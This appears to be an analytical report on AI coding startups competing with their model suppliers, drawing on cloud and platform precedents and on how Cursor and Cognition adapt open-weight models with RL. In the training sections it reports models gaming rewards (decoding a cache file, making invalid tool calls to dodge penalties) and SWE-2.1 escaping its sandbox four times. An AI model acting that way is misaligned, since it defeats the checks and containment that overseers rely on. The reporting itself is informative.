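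Renting models also let Replit benefit from competition between its suppliers. Its discounted contract with OpenAI, at over $100 million a year, equals at least two-thirds of its revenue run rate in September 2025. Unless Replit is losing a lot of money, its revenue must have grown considerably since then. Amplifying also lists Replit Agent among the three agents with the most visible output on GitHub in December 2026, although it counts each prompt a user gives Replit's agent as a unit, which overstates Replit's output.

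Replit's experience is good evidence that a company can stop training its own models, rent models from competitors and grow quickly. It is much weaker evidence that such a company can earn high margins. With a $100 million token bill and no other direct costs, Replit would need $200 million in revenue for a gross margin of 50%. The discount lowers the bill, but the supplier still receives a large part of what customers pay.

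### Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, launched its app builder in November 2024 and grew using other companies' models. It reached $100 million in annualized revenue in eight months and $200 million about four months later, while Claude Code was also growing. Rojas names Lovable as one of the companies behind the independent group's growth in 2026.

Replit and Lovable are young products in a fast-growing market, so their total revenue could grow even if many customers cancel. We can't tell from it how many customers stay for a second year. They would be stronger examples if they published retention figures, especially for the months after a supplier launched a similar product.

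### Whether they have the same buyers as Claude Code

Replit and Lovable may have done well partly because Claude Code wasn't aimed at their customers. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Semafor in January 2025 that "we don't care about professional coders anymore". Lovable had about 180,000 paying subscribers and $75 million in annualized revenue in July 2025, or roughly $35 a month per subscriber. That is about a fifth of what the average Claude Code developer used in tokens each month in early 2026.

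The products also differ. Someone who asks Lovable for a booking website wants a working site, with a database, user accounts and hosting. Lovable and Replit provide these along with the code. Claude Code changes files in a project, and the programmer using it usually has the rest already. A customer whose app runs on Replit would also have to move it to leave, so leaving is harder for them than for someone who uses Cursor to edit files on their own computer.

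We can't learn much from these two companies about a startup that rents a model and sells an agent to professional programmers. Factory is closer to that case, because it sells to businesses with their own programmers and built its agents to run on several providers' models. Rojas credits it, among others, with leading the independent group's growth. But without its revenue and retention figures, we can't tell how well it competes with Claude Code for the same customers. Cognition also sells to professionals and has grown quickly, but it has adapted its own models, so it isn't a clear case of renting.

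The difference in buyers may not last. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork for people who don't write code. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that Cowork hides the underlying code and that people adopted it faster than they did Claude Code at the same stage. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its main Claude app. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that in the longer term the company aims to have millions of autonomous agents handling assignments that last for weeks.

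Cowork is mainly for office tasks, not for building and hosting apps. But Anthropic already has the model, the coding agent and a product for non-programmers, so adding an app builder would be a fairly small step. It may not be worthwhile while users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month. If that figure rises, Anthropic will have more reason to compete with Replit and Lovable, which will then have to rely more on their hosting and databases to keep customers.

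## What happened to companies that built on clouds, app stores and social networks

Replit and Lovable have grown quickly using other companies' models, but those suppliers have not yet seriously tried to win the startups' customers. Older technology companies depended for years on suppliers that sold a rival product or controlled their access to customers, and we know how most of those cases turned out. The famous cases aren't a fair sample, because companies put out of business early by their suppliers rarely become famous. They can still help explain why some dependent companies did well and others didn't.

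### Netflix, Amazon and the film studios

Netflix moved to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, between 2008 and early 2016. Its membership grew eightfold over that time (Wieczner, 2016, *Netflix Now Depends On Amazon More than Ever Before*). In April 2016, Amazon announced that it would sell Prime Video separately, in direct competition with Netflix (Ingram, 2016, *Amazon Is Only the Tip of the Iceberg for Netflix*). Netflix stayed on AWS and grew from about 75 million members at the end of 2015 to more than 300 million at the end of 2024. There is no public sign that Amazon used its cloud business against Netflix.

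Netflix still runs the vast majority of its computing on AWS and could not easily switch. But its customers pay for films and series, which AWS doesn't supply. Netflix also built its own network for delivering video, the part of the job that moves the most data. A coding startup that rents its model is more exposed to its supplier, because the model does much of the work that customers pay for.

Netflix's dependence on film and television studios was closer to that. It licensed most of its early streaming catalogue from them, and released its first major original series, *House of Cards*, in 2013, while they were still willing to license to it. The studios then launched their own streaming services. Disney announced in 2017 that it would stop supplying new films from 2019, and NBCUniversal took back *The Office*, one of Netflix's most-watched shows in the United States, at the end of 2020.

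By then Netflix had enough shows of its own to keep growing, but they were expensive. In 2019 it spent $3.3 billion more cash than it brought in and ended the year with nearly $15 billion of long-term debt. It also kept licensing other companies' shows.

### Snowflake and Amazon Redshift

Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a database for analysing large amounts of business data, and much of it runs on AWS. Amazon launched its own data warehouse, Redshift, before Snowflake's product went on sale, so Snowflake knew from the start that its supplier would be a rival. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, listed Snowflake's dependence on AWS among the main risks of owning its shares, because Amazon could change its prices or terms.

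Relying on other companies' servers hasn't done Snowflake much visible damage so far. In the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, its product revenue was $1.23 billion, 30% more than a year earlier, and its product gross profit was $875 million, a margin of 71%. In the year to January 2019, its gross margin on all revenue was 46%, so its margins have improved without it owning the servers.

Snowflake isn't preparing to leave, either. A note to its accounts, *Commitments and Contingencies*, lists minimum payments of $656 million for fiscal 2027 and $797 million for fiscal 2028, mainly for cloud services. In the first quarter of fiscal 2027, Snowflake announced a new $6 billion multi-year agreement with AWS.

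Amazon earns money from its servers whether a business chooses Snowflake or Amazon's own Redshift, so it has a good reason to keep Snowflake as a customer. A model provider has the same reason to supply a coding startup. But Snowflake wrote its own database engine and also offers it on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so if Amazon treated it badly, Snowflake could encourage customers to run the same product there. A coding startup can change models too, but its product may then work noticeably better or worse.

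### Dropbox's move to its own storage

Dropbox stored most of its users' files on Amazon's cloud until it built its own storage system. It leased space in data centres, filled it with its own equipment and finished moving the vast majority of user data in late 2016. Dropbox's 2018 prospectus, which names Amazon among its competitors, gives the results:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $603.8 million | $844.8 million | $1,106.8 million |
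| Cost of revenue | $407.4 million | $390.6 million | $368.9 million |
| Gross margin | 33% | 54% | 67% |
| Capital expenditure | $78.7 million | $115.2 million | $25.3 million |

In 2016, Dropbox paid its outside data centre provider $92.5 million less than the year before but spent $53.0 million more on running its own equipment, a net saving of $39.5 million. Infrastructure costs fell by another $35.1 million in 2017, to about $75 million below their 2015 level, although paying users had risen from 6.5 million to 11 million.

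Owning the storage doesn't account for all of the fall in Dropbox's costs. During the move, Dropbox kept files in both places, which raised its earlier costs and made the later fall look larger. It also cut costs by closing the accounts of many inactive free users.

By a simple calculation, the savings also account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points that Dropbox gained in gross margin, since its 2017 margin would still have been 60% if its costs had been $75 million higher. This understates the benefit, though, because a cloud bill would probably have grown as Dropbox added users.

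### The cost of cloud

In *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox* (2021), Sarah Wang and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z used the example of Dropbox to argue that many software companies were paying too much for the cloud. They estimated that 50 large public software companies together spent $8 billion a year on it. The experts they interviewed thought that running the same work on a company's own equipment would cost a third to a half as much. Halving the bill would save $4 billion a year. Investors were then valuing these companies at 24 to 25 times their gross profit, so the savings would add about $100 billion to their combined value.

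They still thought a startup should begin on the cloud, because it provides computing power as needed and frees engineers to work on the product. They advised designing the system early on so that it could move off the cloud later. Even the most determined companies they spoke to had kept 10% to 30% of their work there.

Corey Quinn, whose company helps businesses manage their AWS bills, replied in *The Trillion-Dollar Paradoxical Arguments of a16z* (2021) that Dropbox was a poor example. Quinn pointed out that Dropbox, unlike most companies, had one very large, predictable job that its engineers understood well. Quinn also thought that engineers were scarce and that a growing company would do better to have them build features it could sell.

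Dropbox's $75 million savings figure already allows for much of the roughly $200 million it spent on capital equipment, because its reported costs include depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. Quinn was therefore only partly right to doubt the figure because of that spending, though it may leave out the cost of some of the engineers who designed the system. Quinn's doubts about the stock market look better in hindsight. Software valuations fell sharply in 2022, and at ten times gross profit the same $4 billion would add $40 billion in market value.

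A coding startup can gain much more from owning its model than a typical software company can from owning its servers. Wang and Casado found that contracted cloud spending averaged half of a company's cost of revenue, which is $12.5 million a year for a software company with $100 million in annual revenue and a 75% gross margin. If that company spent $50 million to halve its cloud bill, it would save $6.25 million a year and recover the money in eight years. A startup with the same revenue that pays $90 million a year in model fees, as in Warp's example, would save $45 million a year by halving its bill and recover the same $50 million in just over a year.

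Dropbox's files stayed the same when it moved them to its own disks, but when a startup switches to its own model, the work may be worse. A model can also fall behind within months, whereas servers last for several years.

### MongoDB, Elastic and Amazon's versions of their software

MongoDB makes a database and Elastic makes a search engine, Elasticsearch. Both companies published their source code and made money partly from hosted versions, which run on Amazon's AWS and other clouds. Amazon could therefore supply both companies and also sell close substitutes for their software.

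Amazon began selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch in 2015. In January 2021, Elastic changed its licence to stop cloud companies from selling the software as a service without its agreement. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it into a separate product, OpenSearch. MongoDB had tightened its licence in October 2018. Three months later, Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database it wrote itself to work with programs designed for an older version of MongoDB.

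The licence changes didn't stop Amazon from competing, but MongoDB and Elastic kept growing. MongoDB's revenue rose from about $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2 billion in the year to January 2025. Elastic's rose from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to nearly $1.5 billion four years later. In 2024 Elastic offered its software under an open-source licence again.

Both companies led the development of their own software, so Amazon had to keep up with them. They could also offer the same product on several clouds. A coding startup that rents its model is in a weaker position because its supplier develops the model and usually gets to use it first.

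A startup that adapts an open-weight model is more like Amazon in these disputes. If the developer changes the licence for its next model, the startup can normally keep using the version it already has, on the old terms. But it would have to improve that model itself, with far fewer engineers than Amazon had.

### Zynga and Facebook

Zynga made *FarmVille* and other Facebook games. It said in its 2011 prospectus that it got "substantially all" of its revenue and players through Facebook. When players spent Facebook's virtual currency in Zynga's games, Facebook kept 30%. *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) mentions this fee as an example of how a platform can take profit from the companies that depend on it without competing with them.

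Facebook hurt Zynga without making its own games. Zynga found new players through notifications and posts that its games sent to players' friends. Many people found these messages annoying, and Facebook began to restrict them in 2010. Zynga had some influence because it provided 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, but in late 2012 the two companies agreed to end most of Zynga's special treatment. Zynga's revenue fell from $1.28 billion in 2012 to $873 million in 2013 and $690 million in 2014.

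Zynga declined partly because of Facebook, but also because people were moving from computers to phones and it was slow to follow them. It eventually recovered by making and buying mobile games, and Take-Two Interactive bought it for $12.7 billion in 2022. By then Apple and Google, rather than Facebook, were taking a share of its sales.

A coding startup usually finds and bills its own customers, so its model provider can't cut it off from them the way Facebook could. The exception is a startup whose customers use it through their ChatGPT subscriptions, because OpenAI could stop allowing that.

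### Twitter's limits on outside apps

In Twitter's early years, many people read and posted tweets through apps made by other companies. Twitter gave these apps its data for free through its API. In 2010, it bought one of them, Tweetie, and turned it into its official iPhone app. In August 2012, it announced that an outside app would need permission to have more than 100,000 users. Apps that already had more could only double their user numbers.

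Some developers adapted to the limit by charging more. Tapbots launched the Mac version of its app, Tweetbot, at $20, partly because it could serve only a limited number of users. Twitter tolerated the remaining apps for another decade. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Tweetbot and other leading apps stopped working without warning. A week later, Twitter changed its rules to ban substitutes for its own products. Tapbots soon released an app for Mastodon, another social network, but Twitterrific, another Twitter app, shut down after about 16 years.

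Many users thought third-party apps such as Tapbots' Tweetbot were better than Twitter's own, but that didn't protect the apps when Twitter cut off their access, because nobody else could supply Twitter's posts. When Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, Windsurf could at least send its users to Gemini. A coding startup would be as exposed as Tapbots if its customers would accept only one provider's model.

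### Spotify and Apple Music

Spotify depended on Apple to reach people with iPhones. Apple took 30% of the price of subscriptions sold inside apps, so Spotify charged €12.99 a month there and €9.99 on its website. In 2015 Apple launched its own streaming service, Apple Music, at €9.99, and didn't have to pay the fee. Anthropic and OpenAI can put coding startups in a very similar position by charging them for models while selling competing products.

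Spotify stopped selling new subscriptions in its iPhone app in 2016 and sold them on its website. But Apple's rules barred music services from telling users in their apps about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019. In March 2024, the Commission found these rules illegal and fined Apple more than €1.8 billion. Apple appealed, arguing that Spotify had become Europe's largest music streaming service and paid Apple nothing.

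Spotify stayed ahead of Apple Music throughout, and in 2024 it made its first annual profit. So a company can beat its supplier's rival product even when the supplier has a large cost advantage. It helped that Spotify could sell subscriptions outside the App Store and also ran on Android phones. The Commission's decision came almost nine years after Apple Music launched, which would be much too late for most startups.

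Spotify pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its largest suppliers, the record companies and other owners of music rights. Because it has to pay them for nearly everything its customers listen to, its gross margin has been much lower than a typical software company's. A startup that relies entirely on other companies' models is in a similar position. But the record companies don't run major streaming services of their own, so they need Spotify to do well. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell their own coding agents, have less reason to care whether an independent one survives.

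### Studies of what happens when a platform competes

Economists have compared products that a platform competed with to similar products that it left alone. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) examined 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon's website in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose products with higher sales and better reviews.

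Amazon was less likely to choose products that took more work to sell. Zhu and Liu measured this work by counting sellers' answers to customers' questions. Each extra answer a month reduced the odds that Amazon would choose the product by about 10%. A coding startup might similarly be safer if it did work that its supplier didn't want to do, such as connecting an agent to a customer's old internal systems.

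Zhu and Liu then matched each product that Amazon entered with a similar one it had not. After Amazon entered, shoppers paid about $1.84 less for shipping and the products sold better, but the original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering them. Sellers that had competed with Amazon also reduced the number of products they listed by 24% compared with other sellers, so Amazon's entry made them less willing to invest in its platform.

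The 3% figure shouldn't reassure coding startups. Amazon picked the most attractive of millions of products, and coding is one of the most valuable uses of AI models. The main model providers have already entered that market.

Wen and Zhu studied how developers react before a platform owner competes with them. Google often followed Apple into new kinds of app, so when Apple launched one on the iPhone, Android developers had reason to expect Google to do the same. The study covered flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a phone to a single app. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised their prices by 1.8%. They also shifted some effort to other apps, updating existing ones 4% more and releasing 3% to 10% more new ones.

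Foerderer and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found the opposite effect after Google launched its own photo app, Google Photos, in 2015. They followed 6,620 apps and estimated that Google's entry made major updates to competing photo apps 9.6% more likely. In an earlier version of the study (2016), the evidence favoured the explanation that Google had drawn attention to photo apps in general, bringing other developers more customers and feedback, over the explanation that developers were racing to keep up with Google.

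### Why the studies disagree

Zhu and Liu counted how many products a seller listed, while the two studies of Android mainly measured updates to apps. An Amazon seller usually offers exactly the same item as Amazon and can't improve it, whereas an app developer can add a feature that Google's app lacks.

Timing might also explain part of the difference. The threat of entry gives developers a reason to worry without bringing them new users, and the extra attention comes only when the platform launches its product. But timing can't explain all of it. Wen and Zhu found in an earlier version of their study, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), that innovation on the affected apps fell further after Google entered.

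The type of app is probably more important. A flashlight app has little left to offer once the phone has a flashlight built in, while photo apps can specialise in editing, filters or printing. The developers differ too, and the stronger ones reacted in the same way in both studies. In Wen and Zhu's, developers with popular apps increased innovation on them by 7.8% when Google threatened to enter, and Foerderer and colleagues found that larger, more diversified developers benefited most from the extra attention.

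A larger study, *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026), supports the view that the effects depend on the market. It examined 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple launched an app or iPhone feature that competed with outside developers, using similar Android apps for comparison. On average, 22% fewer new competitors entered afterwards, but existing apps were no more likely to leave. Many markets showed no detectable effect on most measures, and the effects in others went in opposite directions.

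Leyden also measured how closely each app resembled Apple's product. Ratings, a rough guide to demand, grew faster for apps that differed from it, but not for its closest competitors. More developers began charging for their apps, although Apple's were free.

AI coding seems to fit this pattern, since spending on other products also grew as Claude Code and Codex drew attention to coding agents. Leyden's results suggest that Replit and Lovable, which serve people who don't write code, should benefit more from this attention than a startup selling a similar agent to the same programmers. They also suggest that fewer people will start such companies, which wouldn't show up in the revenue of existing ones.

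None of these studies tracked the developers' profits. An app that gets more updates isn't necessarily earning more, since its developer may be working harder just to keep its customers.

### How the cases compare with coding models

The table compares the cases on five points that affected how the dependent companies fared.

| Company and supplier | Could it replace the supplier? | Supplier's share of revenue | Did the supplier sell the same product? | Did the supplier control access to customers? | How fast did the rented product improve? |
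|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix and AWS | With difficulty | Small | Yes | No | Steadily |
| Netflix and the studios | Yes, by making its own shows | Large | Yes, later | No | Old shows kept much of their value |
| Snowflake and AWS | Partly, with two other clouds | Under 29% of product revenue | Yes | No | Steadily |
| Dropbox and AWS | Yes, with its own storage | At least 15% in 2015 | Partly | No | Slowly |
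| MongoDB, Elastic and AWS | Partly, with other clouds | Under 30% | Yes | No | Steadily |
| Zynga and Facebook | Not on Facebook | 30% of players' spending | No | Yes | Its value to Zynga fell |
| Twitter apps and Twitter | No | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| Spotify and Apple | Not on iPhones | 30% of sales in the app | Yes | Partly | Slowly |
| A coding startup and its model provider | Usually, but few make top models | Often more than half | Yes | Usually not | New models every few months |

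The companies that suffered most, Zynga and the makers of Twitter apps, could reach their customers only through their supplier. Whether the supplier offered a competing product mattered less. Netflix, Snowflake, MongoDB, Elastic and Spotify all competed with a supplier and grew, and each could sell to customers without that supplier's permission. Most coding startups can do the same, which is encouraging for them.

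The cloud cases are less encouraging about margins. Snowflake earns a gross margin of 71% on rented servers because the servers cost less than 29% of its product revenue. A coding startup that spends most of its revenue on API fees can't earn a similar margin, however good its relationship with its supplier. To get there, it would need to raise its prices, get a large discount or use cheaper models.

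Dropbox is the best precedent for a startup that wants its own model to save money. Storing files was a large, predictable job, and Dropbox could do it as well as Amazon did. Code completion and routine edits may be similar jobs. The comparison fails for the hardest programming tasks, where the startup may lose customers if its cheaper model does worse work.

Netflix's relationship with the film studios seems closest to a coding startup's relationship with its model suppliers. The studios supplied much of what Netflix's customers paid for, took a large share of its revenue and then started competing with it. Netflix had begun making its own shows years before that and kept licensing others, much as Cursor developed Composer while still selling access to Claude and GPT. Both also needed a lot of capital, which Netflix borrowed and Cursor got by selling itself to SpaceX.

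But Netflix could replace *The Office* with any other show that people wanted to watch, and a good series could attract viewers for years. A coding startup's model has to do the same tasks as its supplier's, and customers can compare the two directly. If the supplier releases a much better model six months later, the startup may have to train again.

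## Adapting an open-weight model: what Cursor and Cognition did

A startup that has to retrain every few months can skip the most expensive stage by starting from weights another company has trained and published. Cursor and Cognition have both done this and described the steps in some detail.

### Choosing a base model

For Composer 2, which it released in March 2026, Cursor considered three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cursor tested the models' more basic abilities rather than their performance as coding agents, because later training could change that performance drastically.

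| Model | Answers about software libraries (higher is better) | Errors in tracking edits to a file (lower is better) | Errors in predicting Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, citing its general strength and its efficiency on Cursor's systems, although DeepSeek did better on two of the three tests. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The computing needed for each token depends mostly on the smaller number, so a very large model of this kind can be fairly cheap to run.

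### Further training on code

Cursor then continued Kimi's pre-training on text that was mostly code. To check whether this was worth doing, it took three copies of a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, gave each a different amount of the same training, and then put them all through identical reinforcement learning (RL). The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned during RL.

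This step is optional. Cognition went straight to RL for its two strongest models, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1. For the smaller SWE-2 Flash, it first trained the base on a few trillion tokens of code, scientific articles and other text (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2 Flash*, 2026). It compared possible mixtures by how many tokens each needed to bring the model to the same accuracy, and it saved the scarcest, highest-quality text for last.

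### How one task becomes a training signal

RL needs tasks whose results a computer can check. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to produce them in bulk. An agent receives a working project with a large set of tests and deletes the code for one feature. The task is to write that feature again, and the project's tests check the result.

Suppose the project is a calendar app and the missing feature is recurring events. The model attempts the task eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the project, and two attempts pass the tests. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. The training algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward, so the two successes score +0.75 and the six failures score −0.25. It then adjusts the weights to make the text and tool calls in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed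 attempts less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution or work out where a failed attempt went wrong.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones during the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2.

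Many versions of this algorithm also divide each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Cursor left that step out. If all eight attempts passed and one earned 0.01 less for being slightly wordy, dividing by the tiny standard deviation would make that difference count as much as failing the tests.

The reward covers more than passing tests. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also subtracts a penalty for effort, *x*, which combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used:

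*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

The constants *k* and *q* control how quickly the penalty flattens. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. A wasted step therefore raises the penalty a lot on a quick fix but only slightly on a long task.

A single reward at the end of hundreds of tool calls gives little information about any one of them. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake barely affects the result. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and recorded the model's new probabilities for its next words. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

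Models also find ways to earn rewards without doing the work. In one feature-deletion task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover part of the deleted code. Cognition had a more serious problem with SWE-2.1, which found new ways out of its sandbox, the sealed environment for its practice tasks, four times during training. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), an automatic alarm alerted researchers each time. A startup that trains this way therefore needs people to monitor the training as well as run it.

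### Training with the product's own tools

Cursor runs these practice tasks in the same harness that its customers use. It keeps a separate copy of its production servers for training because some tools, such as the one that searches code by meaning, need those servers to work. Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine, on the same system that runs Cursor's cloud agents. A startup that already sells cloud agents has therefore built part of what it needs for training.

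Cursor's best evidence that this helps comes from long tasks, where the agent has to summarise its earlier work to stay within the context window. During training, the final reward also applies to these summaries, so the model learns which details it will need later. Chan and colleagues found that summaries trained this way consistently led to fewer errors, and used far fewer tokens, than summaries requested with a separate prompt.

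Their benchmark results also suggest that a model performs worse in an unfamiliar harness. Moonshot reported a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of programming problems, but Kimi scored only 65.1 in Cursor's harness. Composer 2 scored 73.7 there, so on this test much of Cursor's training may have gone into recovering the points Kimi lost in the new harness. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, Composer 2 scored 61.7, well above Kimi's 47.3 in Cursor's harness and 50.8 in Moonshot's own test, so the training must have added ability too.

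Rented models can have the same problem. OpenAI reported a score of 75.1 for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, but Cursor measured 66.5, partly because OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks. A startup can adjust its harness to suit a rented model, but if it has its own model, it can adjust the model as well.

### Usage data as a training asset

Practice tasks can simulate a programmer's computer much more accurately than a programmer's behavior, so Cursor also trains on its customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current model, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights, and runs its benchmarks to check that nothing has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

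Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing users who had the updated model with users who didn't. Those with the updated model kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

Models can also exploit rewards based on user feedback. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor had to change the rewards both times.

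This kind of learning favours large companies because the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data. If collecting the data took most of the five hours, a startup with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would need about three weeks for each update. Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from the users of their own agents in the same way, so usage data is more useful for keeping up with them than for getting ahead. This data may also become harder to collect as agents work for hours without supervision, although Jackson and colleagues expect the less frequent feedback to be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

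### Running the finished model

A company that holds a model's weights can choose which chips to run it on, which a startup that uses Claude or GPT through an API can't do. Cognition uses specialised chips from Cerebras for speed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) gives the model's top speed as 950 tokens per second, 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Cerebras, free users of the next version, SWE-1.6, got about 200 tokens per second from ordinary graphics chips, while users of a faster tier got 950.

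Neither company has said what its training cost, but the author lists give some idea of the staff involved. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* credits 54 people, and Cognition's account of SWE-1.7, a model it released in July 2026, has 17 authors. Cursor spread the GPUs for the work across three regions. It also had to get very small details right, because training broke down after about a hundred steps with one faster but less exact method of division.

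### From Composer to Composer 2.5

Cursor released the first Composer on October 29, 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *Composer* that the model's most striking feature was its speed. Cursor said it was four times as fast as similarly intelligent models. Cursor didn't say which model it had started from and avoided the question when asked.

The scores below come from Cursor. Figures in brackets are other companies' scores for their own models. Cursor measured the rest itself, except Opus's unbracketed Terminal-Bench score, which is the public leaderboard's result for Opus with Claude Code. CursorBench is Cursor's private benchmark.

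| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On the two public tests, Kimi K2.5 almost matched Composer 1.5 before Cursor trained it further. Anyone could download for free a model that scored roughly as well as the one Cursor had built over two generations of its own training. Cursor then raised Kimi K2.5's scores by 8.6 points on one test and 14.4 on the other, so the improvement from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 came from both the training and the choice of base model.

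Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, and Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) presented it as an effort to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cursor named Kimi K2.5 and explained the choice in its technical report from the same month. Some articles still wrongly say that Cursor trained Composer 2 from scratch.

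Composer 2.5 followed a few months later and started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, so its improvement came from Cursor's training alone. In the Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor said it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX.

### Price and cost

The slower versions of Composer 2 and 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the $5 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. The faster version of Composer 2.5, which Cursor's users get by default, costs $3.00, or 60% of the Opus price.

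These are the prices customers pay, and the companies' own costs may be different. If Anthropic's computing costs were about a quarter of its list price, as some estimates suggest, it would have spent about $1.25 to process a million input tokens with Opus. Much of the gap between $5 and $0.50 could therefore be Anthropic's profit. Cursor might spend well under $0.50 to process the same number of tokens with Composer, or it might spend more and sell at a loss to attract users. Cursor also has to recover its training costs, which can't be worked out from either price.

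Cognition's cost comparisons have the same limitation. It reports that SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on one benchmark while costing 64% less. But its benchmark calculates cost from list prices, and Cognition sets SWE-2's list price.

### Cognition's SWE models

The SWE line began at Windsurf, which released SWE-1 in May 2025, two months before Cognition bought the company. Cognition released SWE-1.5 on the same day as Cursor's first Composer, and both companies emphasised speed. Cognition has since built much more ambitious models. The table gives scores on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, and an outside one, Terminal-Bench, from the company's announcements since July 2026. Both tests changed between releases, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

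| Model | Base | FrontierCode: Cognition / base / best rival listed | Terminal-Bench: Cognition / base / best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7, July | Kimi K2.7 | 42.3 / 30.1 / 46.5 | 81.5 / 72.7 / 86.9 |
| SWE-2, September | Kimi K3 | 50.0 / 44.2 / 53.3 | 27.3 / 21.5 / 57.9 |
| SWE-2 Flash, November 4 | Inkling-Small | 24.0 / 3.2 / 27.7 | 20.0 / 0.9 / 42.3 |
| SWE-2.1, November 24 | Kimi K3 | 41.3 / 19.9 (Kimi K3.1) / 47.3 | 50.0 / 59.7 (Kimi K3.1) / 65.8 |

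Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.7 and K3 heavily with RL for coding, but Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-1.7* that more RL still helped a lot. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 6 points over Kimi K3 on many benchmarks.

Cognition calls itself an "agent lab", meaning that it works with all the main model providers, gives customers whichever model suits each task, and also trains some models of its own. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that the company tests models on more than 100 categories of software work to match them to tasks. Its security product, for example, uses outside models such as Anthropic's Mythos for deep scans and a version of its own SWE-2.1 for ordinary ones. Cognition is therefore trying to reduce the cost of routine work while still offering the strongest models, not to replace its suppliers.

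### How good the models are

Each company wrote the benchmark on which its models look best, and each had good reasons to write one. Chan and colleagues point out that some models can reproduce answers to public benchmarks from memory, and that public tasks are unusually small and precisely worded. The typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for Cognition's benchmark based on their own projects and set the standards for accepting a solution.

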